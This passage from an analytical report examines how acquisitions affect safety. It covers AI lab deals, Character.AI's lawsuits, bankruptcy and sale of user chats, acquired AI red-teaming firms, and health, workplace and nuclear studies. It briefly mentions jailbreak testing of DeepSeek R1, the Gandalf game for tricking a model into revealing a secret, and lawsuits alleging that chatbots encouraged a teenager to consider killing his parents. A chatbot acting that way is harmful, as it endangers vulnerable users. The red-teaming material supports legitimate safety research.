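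OpenAI brought safety into research, while Google moved responsibility staff out of its research lab, and people worried about both changes. Either arrangement can work if testers see models early and someone is required to act on their findings. Neither company has published enough to show whether it meets those conditions.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon two months before Google did. OpenAI said the terms protected the limits on weapons and surveillance that Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes. xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). So a lab could end up with a contract like Google's without having a parent company.

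Competition is a plausible common cause. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and OpenAI declared its own in late 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its models. By August 2026 Google was behind again, and its Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. Engineers blamed the delays on neglect of coding abilities, not on safety testing, and one described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) links the concentration of AI leaders at Google's headquarters to the same race. People under this pressure have less time to investigate a worrying test result, regardless of who owns their company.

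The race explains the Pentagon agreements less well, since Anthropic was competing just as hard and refused. Government pressure probably mattered more. The Pentagon set the same deadline for every contractor and showed that it would punish one that refused. Anthropic challenged its punishment in court, and a judge later called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Google could not have counted on that.

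Ownership still had its own effect. In predicting that Google would give in, Turner cited its many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. These were the parent company's interests, and a separate DeepMind would have had fewer of them, though also less money to survive a government boycott. Employees who wanted to stop the deal had to persuade executives responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing as well as AI. An independent DeepMind might have signed the same contract, but Hassabis, who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons, would have had to make that decision himself.

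## Company records: hired-away AI teams and purchased AI testing firms

In March 2024, Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman took nearly all the startup's staff to Microsoft. Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. In all three deals, the larger company licensed the startup's technology and hired its staff rather than buying the company, so the products, users and safety promises stayed with the startups.

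### Inflection and Adept

Inflection had made more formal safety commitments than most startups. It had signed the White House's voluntary commitments, was a public benefit corporation, and had published a policy on advanced models before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its chatbot Pi, which had about a million daily users, and hired a new chief executive, Sean White, who shifted the company's focus to business customers.

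None of those commitments prevented the deal, and a public benefit charter can't make engineers stay. In May 2024, two months after the departures, Inflection signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul, including a promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks by February 2025. It was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the evaluation group METR had listed by March 2025. This may have mattered little, because Inflection had mostly stopped competing to build the most capable models. Microsoft published its framework on time, so the engineers had moved to a firm with a fuller written policy. Pi's users stayed with a company that had lost most of the people who understood the chatbot's safeguards.

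Adept built AI agents that operate other software, such as by filling in forms. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several co-founders, and licensed its models, its agent technology and some of its data. The remaining third of the staff kept the business and its customers. Adept had published little about safety and had no large public following, so its records contain almost nothing for comparing safety practices before and after the deal. Luan's team at Amazon released a web-browsing agent called Nova Act in March 2025, a month after Amazon published its safety framework for advanced models.

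### What the competition authorities asked

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued one of the fullest official rulings on these deals in September 2024. It decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger because the staff, their know-how and the licence together amounted to part of a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped the case after a court ruling led seven member states to withdraw their requests for a review. Germany's cartel office concluded that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to act.

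American authorities reportedly inquired into all three deals but blocked none of them. A tougher review would probably have done little for safety, because these officials ask whether a deal will raise prices or remove a rival. They have no particular reason to ask who will monitor a chatbot's conversations with people in distress.

The form of the deal still mattered, because if Google had bought Character.AI outright, it would have owned a chatbot popular with teenagers and had to fix it, close it or defend it under its own name.

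### Character.AI and its founders

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, partly over safety concerns. They left and founded Character.AI in November 2021. This fits the economic argument that a rich company with a reputation to lose will hold back a product that a startup is willing to launch. Character.AI's users chatted with "characters", most of them made by other users. The company always marketed the service as safe for children aged 13 and over, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*.

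Google's deal with Character.AI cost $2.7 billion. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with dozens of colleagues. Google received a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while Character.AI kept the app and responsibility for running it. Shazeer then helped lead Google's work on Gemini, but left for OpenAI less than two years later.

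Weeks after the deal, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that he died by suicide as a result of long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. In Texas, two families sued over harm to children who survived. According to AI News' *Character AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*, they alleged that one chatbot encouraged a 17-year-old with autism to consider killing his parents and that another exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexualised conversations.

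The best-known of these alleged harms happened before the founders left, so their departure did not cause them. Setzer died in February 2024, six months before the deal. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old whose parents sued in 2025, died in November 2023. Shazeer and De Freitas were running the company on both dates. Even Siegler (2026), who calls the deal a total failure, accepts in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that the problems began earlier. He argues that losing its best people can't have helped the company deal with those problems, which is reasonable but hard to test.

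### Safety measures after the deal

Character.AI's written safeguards grew after the founders left. On the day Garcia sued in October 2024, the company announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months. It had also added a message directing users who mentioned suicide to a helpline. Some of this work may have begun under Shazeer, since the six-month period started in April. In December, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers.

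The largest change came in October 2025, when Character.AI decided to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to pressure from lawmakers and the growing number of lawsuits. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify which users were children. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2026 the company announced better monitoring of conversations and more help for users who expressed thoughts of self-harm.

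As at Uber's ATG, Character.AI's reforms followed deaths and came under outside pressure, so the deal deserves little of the credit. The deal may have made safety work harder. AI News reported that Character.AI came to rely on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others. The departure of the team that had built the company's own models probably contributed to that change, although cost was also a reason. A company that adapts other firms' models can add filters and further training, but it has less control over how the underlying model learned to behave.

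### Who answered for the harm

Garcia sued Google and both founders along with Character.AI, even though a licence-and-hire deal is supposed to leave a startup's liabilities with the startup. Google argued that the two companies were separate, but in May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the claims against it. The claims relied partly on Google's earlier role in developing the technology, so a firm that hires engineers it has never employed may be safer from such suits than one that rehires its own.

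The Garcia case and four related suits settled in principle in January 2026, before any court had found anyone liable. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the terms are confidential, so it is unclear who paid. The families gained a great deal from being able to sue Google if it paid most of the money, but the suits may have hastened Character.AI's collapse if that company paid.

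The founders also remained at legal risk after they left. In a complaint the same month as the settlement, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused both the founders and the company of unfair and deceptive practices. An engineer who expects such a suit has a personal reason to care about a product's safety even after changing employers, though a rich new employer may agree to cover the cost.

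### The bankruptcy

Disney announced on 18 September 2026 that it had hired Character.AI's next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI's notice of its bankruptcy sale, lists a services agreement between the two companies with the same date. Anand took many of his technical staff with him, Siegler writes. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and Disney offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. This was the second time in just over two years that a large company had hired Character.AI's leader and sought to license its technology without taking over the chatbot.

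CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for its bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that it owed more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports a fuller explanation from the court filings, where the company said that legal costs contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. That is believable for a free chatbot that cost millions of dollars a month to run, and it means that a more cautious Character.AI might have failed anyway.

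Shavell's model of the firm that can't pay for the harm it causes fits this outcome well. Two years after a $2.7 billion deal, the company that still ran the product could not pay its debts. In this kind of bankruptcy sale, the buyer asks the court to let it take the assets free of most earlier claims. Families who have not settled may have to compete with other creditors for the sale proceeds, unless they can also recover from Google or the founders.

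### The sale of the chats

Character.AI's most sensitive asset was its record of what users had told it. The platform had more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. Users had discussed eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale would also include the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. These scores came from good safety monitoring, but selling them made them dangerous, because scores that help a safety team find vulnerable teenagers could help an advertiser or a blackmailer find them too.

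Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the policy still applied during the bankruptcy. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. They warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that Character.AI's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions the attorneys general had set.

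Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, the first bidder for the platform, offered $10 million. It was formed the day before Character.AI selected it in mid-November. Under its contract, the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The states complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, then revealed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

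By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations. A week later the same bidder won the auction on different terms. The buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winning bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported.

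The states probably deserve much of the credit for the exclusion, since it matches part of what they asked for and the first contract lacked it. The price tripled despite the exclusion, so the buyer seems to have wanted the platform more than the children's chats. The buyer still gets adults' chats with the platform, and the exclusion has gaps. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 when signing up has an adult account. Someone who used the service at 16 and is now 18 may also count as an adult, although the states had objected to selling any chats that users created as minors.

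The buyer has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, and the court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Unless a binding term or a law prevented it, the buyer could later let teenagers back into open-ended chats. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it applies to whoever owns the platform, regardless of the buyer's promise.

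### Four purchased testing firms

Several startups whose product is safety testing itself have been acquired since 2024, including Protect AI, which the security company Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025. Of the four in the table, Cisco and Check Point, which sell security products, bought one each. Beacon Software, which owns small software businesses, bought another, and OpenAI, which builds the kind of models these firms test, bought the fourth.

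| Firm and buyer | Open tools | Use by the buyer's rivals | Published research after the deal | Tests the owner's products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence, Cisco (2024) | Cisco has released open security tools and an open model | Customers can test models from many developers | Yes, including attacks on well-known models | No public results |
| Lakera, Check Point (2025) | Released an open benchmark | Anyone can use the benchmark | Yes, with a British government institute | No public results |
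| Haize Labs, Beacon (September 2026) | Future unclear | Future unclear | Too early to judge | Yes, this is the team's new job |
| Promptfoo, OpenAI (announced March 2026) | Founders promised to keep the software open source | The existing licence allows it | Too early to judge | Planned, inside OpenAI's Frontier platform |

Robust Intelligence's researchers kept publishing under Cisco. In January 2025, they and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 50 harmful prompts from a public test set, and the model blocked none of them. Earlier that month, Cisco had announced a product that protects companies against such attacks. A security company gains customers when models look unsafe, so its bias is the opposite of a developer's. Because the prompts were public, other researchers could check the result, which is a better safeguard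 than trusting Cisco's motives.

Lakera had collected attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI model into revealing a secret. In October 2025, weeks after Check Point announced the purchase, Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute released a benchmark built from such attacks and used it to compare 31 models. But Lakera must have done most of that work before the sale, so the benchmark is weak evidence of what Check Point will fund in later years.

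Haize Labs changed direction much more. It had tested models and built safeguards for the leading AI laboratories, sold monitoring software to large companies and helped small businesses for free. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that its staff will become Beacon's applied research group, serving 45 software companies whose customers range from campgrounds to construction firms. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, will lead the AI system that Beacon installs across those companies, so he will be responsible for making it useful and, presumably, for much of its testing. Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, combined similar roles before the Tempe crash.

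Promptfoo's public code is the best protected of the four. Its open-source licence lets anyone, including OpenAI's competitors, copy, change and use the software, and OpenAI can't withdraw that permission for versions already released. But people keep inventing new attacks, so a testing tool quickly goes out of date if nobody updates it. A rival could take over the public code, but it would need its own engineers to maintain it and would not get Promptfoo's private data or paid services.

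### Conflict of interest and reach

The conflict of interest is greatest at OpenAI. A bank might use Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with one from Anthropic. OpenAI benefits if its model scores better, and engineers could skew the comparison without falsifying results. They could add new attacks on other companies' models sooner, or fix a false alarm sooner when it affects an OpenAI model. The bank's test results could also reveal weaknesses in a competitor's model to OpenAI. OpenAI could reduce these risks by publishing the scoring rules, keeping customers' results away from its model developers, and letting outsiders rerun the comparisons.

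However, a parent company can give testers access and customers they would not get on their own. Beacon's companies serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, including campgrounds, few of which would hire a red-teaming firm themselves. A tester inside OpenAI could examine a system while engineers can still redesign it, whereas an outside contractor may see it for only two weeks before launch.

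If a hypothetical model has ten serious faults, an outside tester with limited access might find six. The developer might fix four of them, and the tester might publish the other two. An in-house tester might find nine, of which the developer fixes seven, and publish none. The model's users are safer in the second case because three serious faults remain instead of six. But customers choosing between models and regulators deciding whether to act learn less, and they can't tell this developer from one that found nine faults and fixed two.

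A testing firm loses less independence when it is sold than it may seem to if the laboratories it tests were already paying it. A laboratory that hires an outside tester can usually choose what the tester examines, restrict what the tester publishes and give the next contract to someone else. Haize's work for the laboratories was probably useful to them, but the public couldn't rely on it to expose a fault that a client wanted to hide. The British institute that worked with Lakera is different, because the government pays for it and no AI company can buy it.

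Outsiders have very little evidence about how these purchases turned out. Haize and Beacon did not disclose the terms of their deal, and purchases of this size are too small for a company like Cisco to report separately. None of the four buyers has published how many faults its new testers found in its own products, how many it fixed, or whether the testers could stop a release. The public record is mostly announcements, open-source code and research the firms chose to publish, and research about other companies' models is the easiest kind for an owner to approve.

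## Statistical studies: acquisitions in other safety-critical industries

Hundreds of hospitals and dialysis clinics have changed owners, so researchers can compare many acquired sites with similar sites that kept their owners, which isn't possible with only six technology companies. The results are mixed. For example, deaths rose after large chains bought dialysis clinics, but workplace injuries fell after investment firms bought publicly traded companies.

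### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which takes the change at acquired sites and subtracts the change at similar sites that were not acquired. Suppose a chain buys fifty clinics, and infections there fall from 12 to 10 per 1,000 patients a year. Over the same period, infections at clinics that stayed independent fall from 9 to 6, perhaps because a better disinfectant came on the market. The method would estimate that infections at the acquired clinics were 1 per 1,000 higher than they would have been without the acquisition.

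| Infections per 1,000 patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics the chain bought | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| Clinics that stayed independent | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +1 |

The chain could truthfully say that infections fell after it took over. But they fell by one less per 1,000 patients than they did elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the purchase is one extra infection per 1,000 patients. Looking only at the period after the sale would be unfair to the chain, because it would show a gap of four infections when the gap was already three before the chain arrived.

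The estimate depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the sale, infections at the fifty clinics would also have fallen by three. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether infections in the two groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the sale. If the fifty clinics were already improving more slowly than the others, the extra infection may just be the old pattern continuing. Even a good match before the sale doesn't prove the assumption, because an owner may sell a clinic when he expects problems that the figures don't yet show.

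### Dialysis clinics

Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Large chains bought more than 1,200 independent American dialysis clinics between 1998 and 2010. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) uses the records of nearly a million patients to compare these clinics, before and after the sale, with clinics that stayed independent.

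Patients did worse after chains bought their dialysis clinics. About 75% of new patients in the data survived their first year, and a purchase lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points, which means roughly 13 more deaths per 1,000 new patients. Patients were also 4.2% more likely to be hospitalized in any given month, and 10% more likely to be hospitalized with a blood infection. New patients were 8.5% less likely to receive a kidney transplant or join the waiting list within a year. One measure, the share of patients whose sessions removed enough waste from their blood, clearly improved.

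The clinics also changed their treatment and staffing after they were bought. Doses of Epogen, an anaemia drug that can cause heart problems in excess, rose by 129%, to almost exactly the level at clinics the chains already owned. Medicare, the public insurer that covers most of these patients, paid for the drug by the unit. The bought clinics also switched towards an iron supplement that came in larger vials, since Medicare paid for the whole vial even if staff threw most of it away. The number of nurses per technician fell by about 15%, and each employee looked after about 12% more patients.

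The chains' manuals set out each clinic's procedures, and after a purchase, a patient's Epogen dose became nearly twice as predictable from their medical details. Standardization spread a policy that was profitable and probably harmed patients, although standard procedures can also make care safer.

The study's main weakness is that the chains chose which clinics to buy. But drug doses did not start rising before the sales, and new patients at bought clinics were, if anything, slightly healthier than their predecessors, which should have made the chains look better. The size of the effect may also be specific to the period studied, because in 2011 Medicare began paying a single price for dialysis and drugs together, which removed the financial incentive to give extra Epogen.

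### Nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of debt, aiming to sell them later at a profit. They owned less than 1% of America's skilled nursing homes in 2005 and 9% by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) uses Medicare records to estimate that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11%. The data are national and cover 2000–2017, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021). More than two thirds of American nursing homes are run for profit, so the comparison is largely between private equity and other for-profit owners.

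The homes took in lower-risk patients under private equity, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. Gupta and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect survival. If that assumption holds, the method removes the effect of homes choosing healthier patients. The 11% applies to patients whose choice of home the factor could change, and it may not hold for everyone. The researchers also conclude that the harm fell on a subset of patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards both declined, which makes the result easier to believe.

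### Hospitals

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 American hospitals acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 whose ownership did not change. By the third year after the sale, pat(ients' ratings of their experience at the acquired hospitals had fallen by the equivalent of a move from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Deaths within 30 days of admission and readmissions within 30 days of discharge did not change detectably.

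About 6.5% of patients at the comparison hospitals died within 30 days. Purchases had no statistically significant effect on this rate, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 percentage points to a rise of 0.14. The same proportional increase as in nursing homes would have been about 0.7 points, so these data are strong evidence against harm on that scale at the average hospital. They don't rule out serious harm at a few hospitals, offset by improvements at others.

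In the same study, the parallel trends assumption failed for one measure. Acquired hospitals got better at giving recommended treatments relative to the others, but nearly all of that improvement came before the sales. The researchers rightly called the result inconclusive.

Most of the decline in patients' ratings came from hospitals acquired by poorly rated buyers. Highly rated buyers did not bring a matching improvement. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main results, but it fits what happened in dialysis, where clinics adopted their buyers' habits in place of their own.

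Rural hospitals may be different. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) compared 172 merged hospitals with 266 that stayed independent. Deaths among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, strokes and pneumonia fell more at the merged hospitals. A larger partner's money or specialists could plausibly help a small hospital save more lives. However, the study counted only deaths in hospital, which a hospital can reduce without saving anyone by starting to send its sickest patients elsewhere. Such transfers would affect Beaulieu's 30-day measure less.

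### Injuries at work

In the United States, large employers must keep a log of injuries, and a government survey collects a sample of these logs each year. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) used the survey to follow workplaces owned by companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

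After buyouts of companies that had been listed on the stock market, annual injuries fell by between 0.74 and 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Companies write their own injury logs, so new owners might have discouraged people from reporting injuries. But surprise visits by government safety inspectors also turned up serious violations less often. About a third of inspections found one before buyouts, and afterwards that share fell by 22% to 29% relative to the comparison workplaces, which makes it unlikely that the drop in injuries was only a drop in reporting.

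The reason for the improvement is less certain. Managers told the researchers that the new owners collected more information, including on safety, and monitored it more closely. Injuries also fell more at companies that had shown signs of pressure to produce good short-term results, and less where the buyer had added more debt to the company. But replacing board members made no visible difference, and the signs of short-term pressure are indirect.

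Buyouts of companies that were already private showed no clear pattern. This result may be more relevant to startups, which are also private, but it is weaker because it came from a much smaller group of workplaces.

*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) examines coal mines that moved in the other direction, from private owners to listed companies. Safety got worse, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most, and the decline was greater where the previous owner had strong local ties. Both studies found that stock market ownership can be bad for workers' safety. Many companies that buy technology startups, such as GM, Amazon and Alphabet, are listed.

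### Nuclear plants

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales, though some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it.

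In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) estimated that fires, unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation all fell after the sales. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the same reactors produced much more electricity after the sales, so the new owners don't seem to have improved safety by running the plants less.

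The finding that safety improved has not held up well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with its data and methods. The effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The two sides disagree about how much safety improved, but neither reported that it got worse. It is therefore safer to conclude that there was no clear harm than that safety improved.

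Two other limits matter more for applying the result elsewhere. The plants changed owners and lost their regulated prices at about the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Hausman also acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. If a reactor had a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster in any year and a sale doubled it, fifty sold reactors would produce an average of 0.1 disasters over ten years instead of 0.05. Very likely there would be no disaster in either case, so researchers have to study small malfunctions and hope that these rise and fall with the risk of a disaster.

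### Why the results differ

| Sites sold | What happened to safety | What poor safety cost the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis clinics | Worse | Little, since patients rarely moved |
| Nursing homes | Worse for some patients | Probably little |
| Hospitals | Deaths unchanged, patients' experience slightly worse | Not measured |
| Workplaces of listed companies | Fewer injuries | Lost working time, fines and possibly higher wages |
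| Nuclear plants | No clear harm | Lost income during shutdowns |

The most convincing explanation for the difference is that poor safety costs owners money in some industries but not in others. A nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut down, so maintenance that prevents malfunctions also raises output, which was very profitable in competitive markets. Nursing homes earn margins of only 1% to 2%, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. In the same article, Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, says the homes have little incentive even to keep their patients alive. An owner who improves management will therefore tend to make a nuclear plant safer but a nursing home more dangerous.

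Coal mining complicates this because safety fell where productivity rose, even though an injured miner costs his employer money. Working more slowly can reduce both injuries and output, while fixing machinery can reduce injuries and raise output, so knowing the industry isn't enough to predict which will happen.

Customers can punish an unsafe business only if they notice the problem and can go elsewhere. Dialysis patients often can't go elsewhere, because they travel to a clinic several times a week and the next one may be far away. Eliason and colleagues tested whether the chains had lowered quality because they had bought their local competitors. About two thirds of the purchases did not increase local market concentration, and the harm in those cases was much the same. Hospital patients can judge how staff treat them more easily than they can judge a hospital's death rate, but their experience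 was what got worse, so visibility alone evidently did not protect it.

Inspectors made a difference where they could impose a loss larger than the owner's saving. Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and might not hold under laxer rules. Dialysis clinics were also inspected, but Eliason and colleagues cite a journalist who reviewed the inspection records of more than 1,000 clinics and found filthy or unsafe conditions in almost half. The inspectors had seen the problems, but the penalties were probably too small to change the chains' behaviour.

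The last explanation is that a buyer with ordinary safety practices can look good or bad depending on whom it replaces. Chains replaced clinic owners who were often kidney doctors. The companies that bought nuclear plants replaced utilities that had less reason to avoid shutdowns because regulated prices covered their costs. A startup's previous owners may be investors who want a quick launch, or founders who would rather close the company than take a risk.

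These explanations were proposed after the results were known, and there are nearly as many of them as industries, so they could all fit by chance. Only the test of local competition in dialysis comes close to isolating one of them. A stronger test would follow the same kind of business under different inspectors, or under buyers with different track records.

### Who leaves after a startup is sold

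None of these studies covers technology startups, but J. Daniel Kim has studied what happens to startups' employees after an acquisition. He found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience (Somers, *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*). Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census data on individual employees and suggests that acquired workers leave more often because most of them, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer.

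The comparison is useful to a company deciding whether to buy a team or recruit one. It is less useful for measuring how a sale affects a startup, which would require a comparison with startups that nobody bought. People leave those too, especially when the money runs out, so the share of staff that a startup loses because of the sale could be smaller or larger than the 21-point gap.

Even so, losing a third of employees in one year is a serious threat to knowledge that only a few of them have. A driverless-car company might have three engineers who each understand a different part of the test a car must pass to operate without a driver. If each independently has a 33% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all three stay is 0.67³, or 30%. At the 12% rate for ordinary hires, it is 68%.

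If all three understand the whole test, the company loses the knowledge only if all of them leave. The chance of that is 0.33³, or about 4%, if each decides independently. Teaching colleagues each other's work is much cheaper than persuading everyone to stay. The true risk is higher because colleagues tend to leave together. Kim (2024), in *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, lists founders' departure among the main influences on whether staff stay, along with forced integration and relocation.

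A written safety case lets a newcomer read why the company accepted a risk. It is less likely to record the tests that engineers tried and abandoned, or the sensor reading that an experienced tester has learned not to trust. A parent company could reduce this loss of knowledge by paying safety staff to stay through the first year and to document their work before any reorganisation. Retention bonuses for founders and star researchers may not reach the people who run the tests.

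People who leave an acquired company sometimes keep their knowledge in the industry. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) studied high-tech startups from 1990 to 2011 and found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which employees founded their own companies. Kim suggests that a new owner may not prioritize these employees' ideas. If the new owner rejects a safety engineer's testing method, for example, she might start a company that sells it to the whole industry, which would help safety generally but not in the unit she left.

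Kim's explanation also implies that fewer engineers should leave the hiring firm early after a licence-and-hire deal than after a full purchase, because an engineer who accepts an individual offer has at least chosen the new employer.

### What carries over to driverless cars and AI labs

Acquired units tend to take on the buyer's habits, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to startups. The evidence is clear in dialysis and more tentative in hospitals, and the pattern doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. Looking at how the buyer already runs similar work can therefore help predict what will happen to a startup. This is possible when one self-driving company buys another, as Aurora did, or when a parent merges two AI laboratories. It is less useful for Amazon and Zoox, because Amazon was a retailer and cloud computing company with no driverless taxis of its own.

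The nuclear result applies only partly to driverless taxis. California could ground Cruise much as a nuclear regulator can close a plant. But grounding a fleet that earns little or nothing costs its owner little revenue and may even save money. The owner instead loses time against competitors, and managers trying to stay ahead may take risks that a profitable plant's managers would avoid. As fare revenue grows, a shutdown would cost the taxi companies more, so their incentives should become more like those of nuclear plant owners.

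Hausman also warns that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs because there are no future profits to protect. The same could happen to a fleet or a model that its parent company has quietly decided to abandon. Regulators have the most reason to look closely at a unit in its last months, when its safety staff are probably looking for other jobs.

The studies of workplace injuries are a poor guide to public safety. An injured employee misses work and may demand higher wages, so the employer automatically bears some of the cost. A pedestrian hit by a company's car doesn't work for the company, so lawsuits and regulators have to make it bear the cost. The improvements in those studies also followed buyouts by private equity firms, which have debts and plan to resell the companies they buy, unlike a rich technology company that means to keep them.

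The dialysis study supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning, which also applies to AI laboratories, that rewarding measurable work draws effort away from work that isn't measured. But chatbot customers can switch products easily, while dialysis patients often cannot change clinics. Competition may therefore protect AI users from faults they notice, such as invented facts. It gives little protection to people who never use the model, such as the victims of an attack planned with its help.

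The statistical method will be hard to use on AI. Researchers could study clinics because over a thousand were bought, and each did roughly the same job and reported the same measures before and after its sale. AI laboratories change their products every few months, choose many of their own tests and are rarely acquired. Driverless car companies are somewhat easier to study, since they must report crashes in a common form. After a few more acquisitions and several years of comparable mileage, researchers might be able to do a modest study of minor collisions. Catastrophic AI failures raise the same difficulty as nuclear disasters, and researchers also don't yet know which small failures, if any, correlate with the risk of catastrophe.

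## Legal records: contract terms meant to protect a mission after a sale

Founders selling a company can't wait for better statistics, but they can look at what happened when earlier sellers wrote a mission into the deal. The best-documented terms come from an ice cream maker, a news agency and foreign-owned defence contractors. They protected political campaigning, impartial news and military secrets, not product safety. The difficulty in every case was that, after the sale, the parent owned the company the terms were supposed to protect.

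Five questions help to judge how much a protective term is worth.

1. Who appoints the overseers? If the parent does, it can choose people who agree with it.
2. What can they block? Overseers who can only give advice depend on the parent's goodwill or its fear of bad publicity.
3. Who pays them? A parent that controls the budget can weaken an overseer without breaking any rule.
4. Who has standing to enforce the term? A promise is worth little if the only company entitled to sue belongs to the parent.
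5. Can the parent amend the term? A sole shareholder can usually rewrite a subsidiary's charter, so a durable term needs somebody else's consent.

### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated

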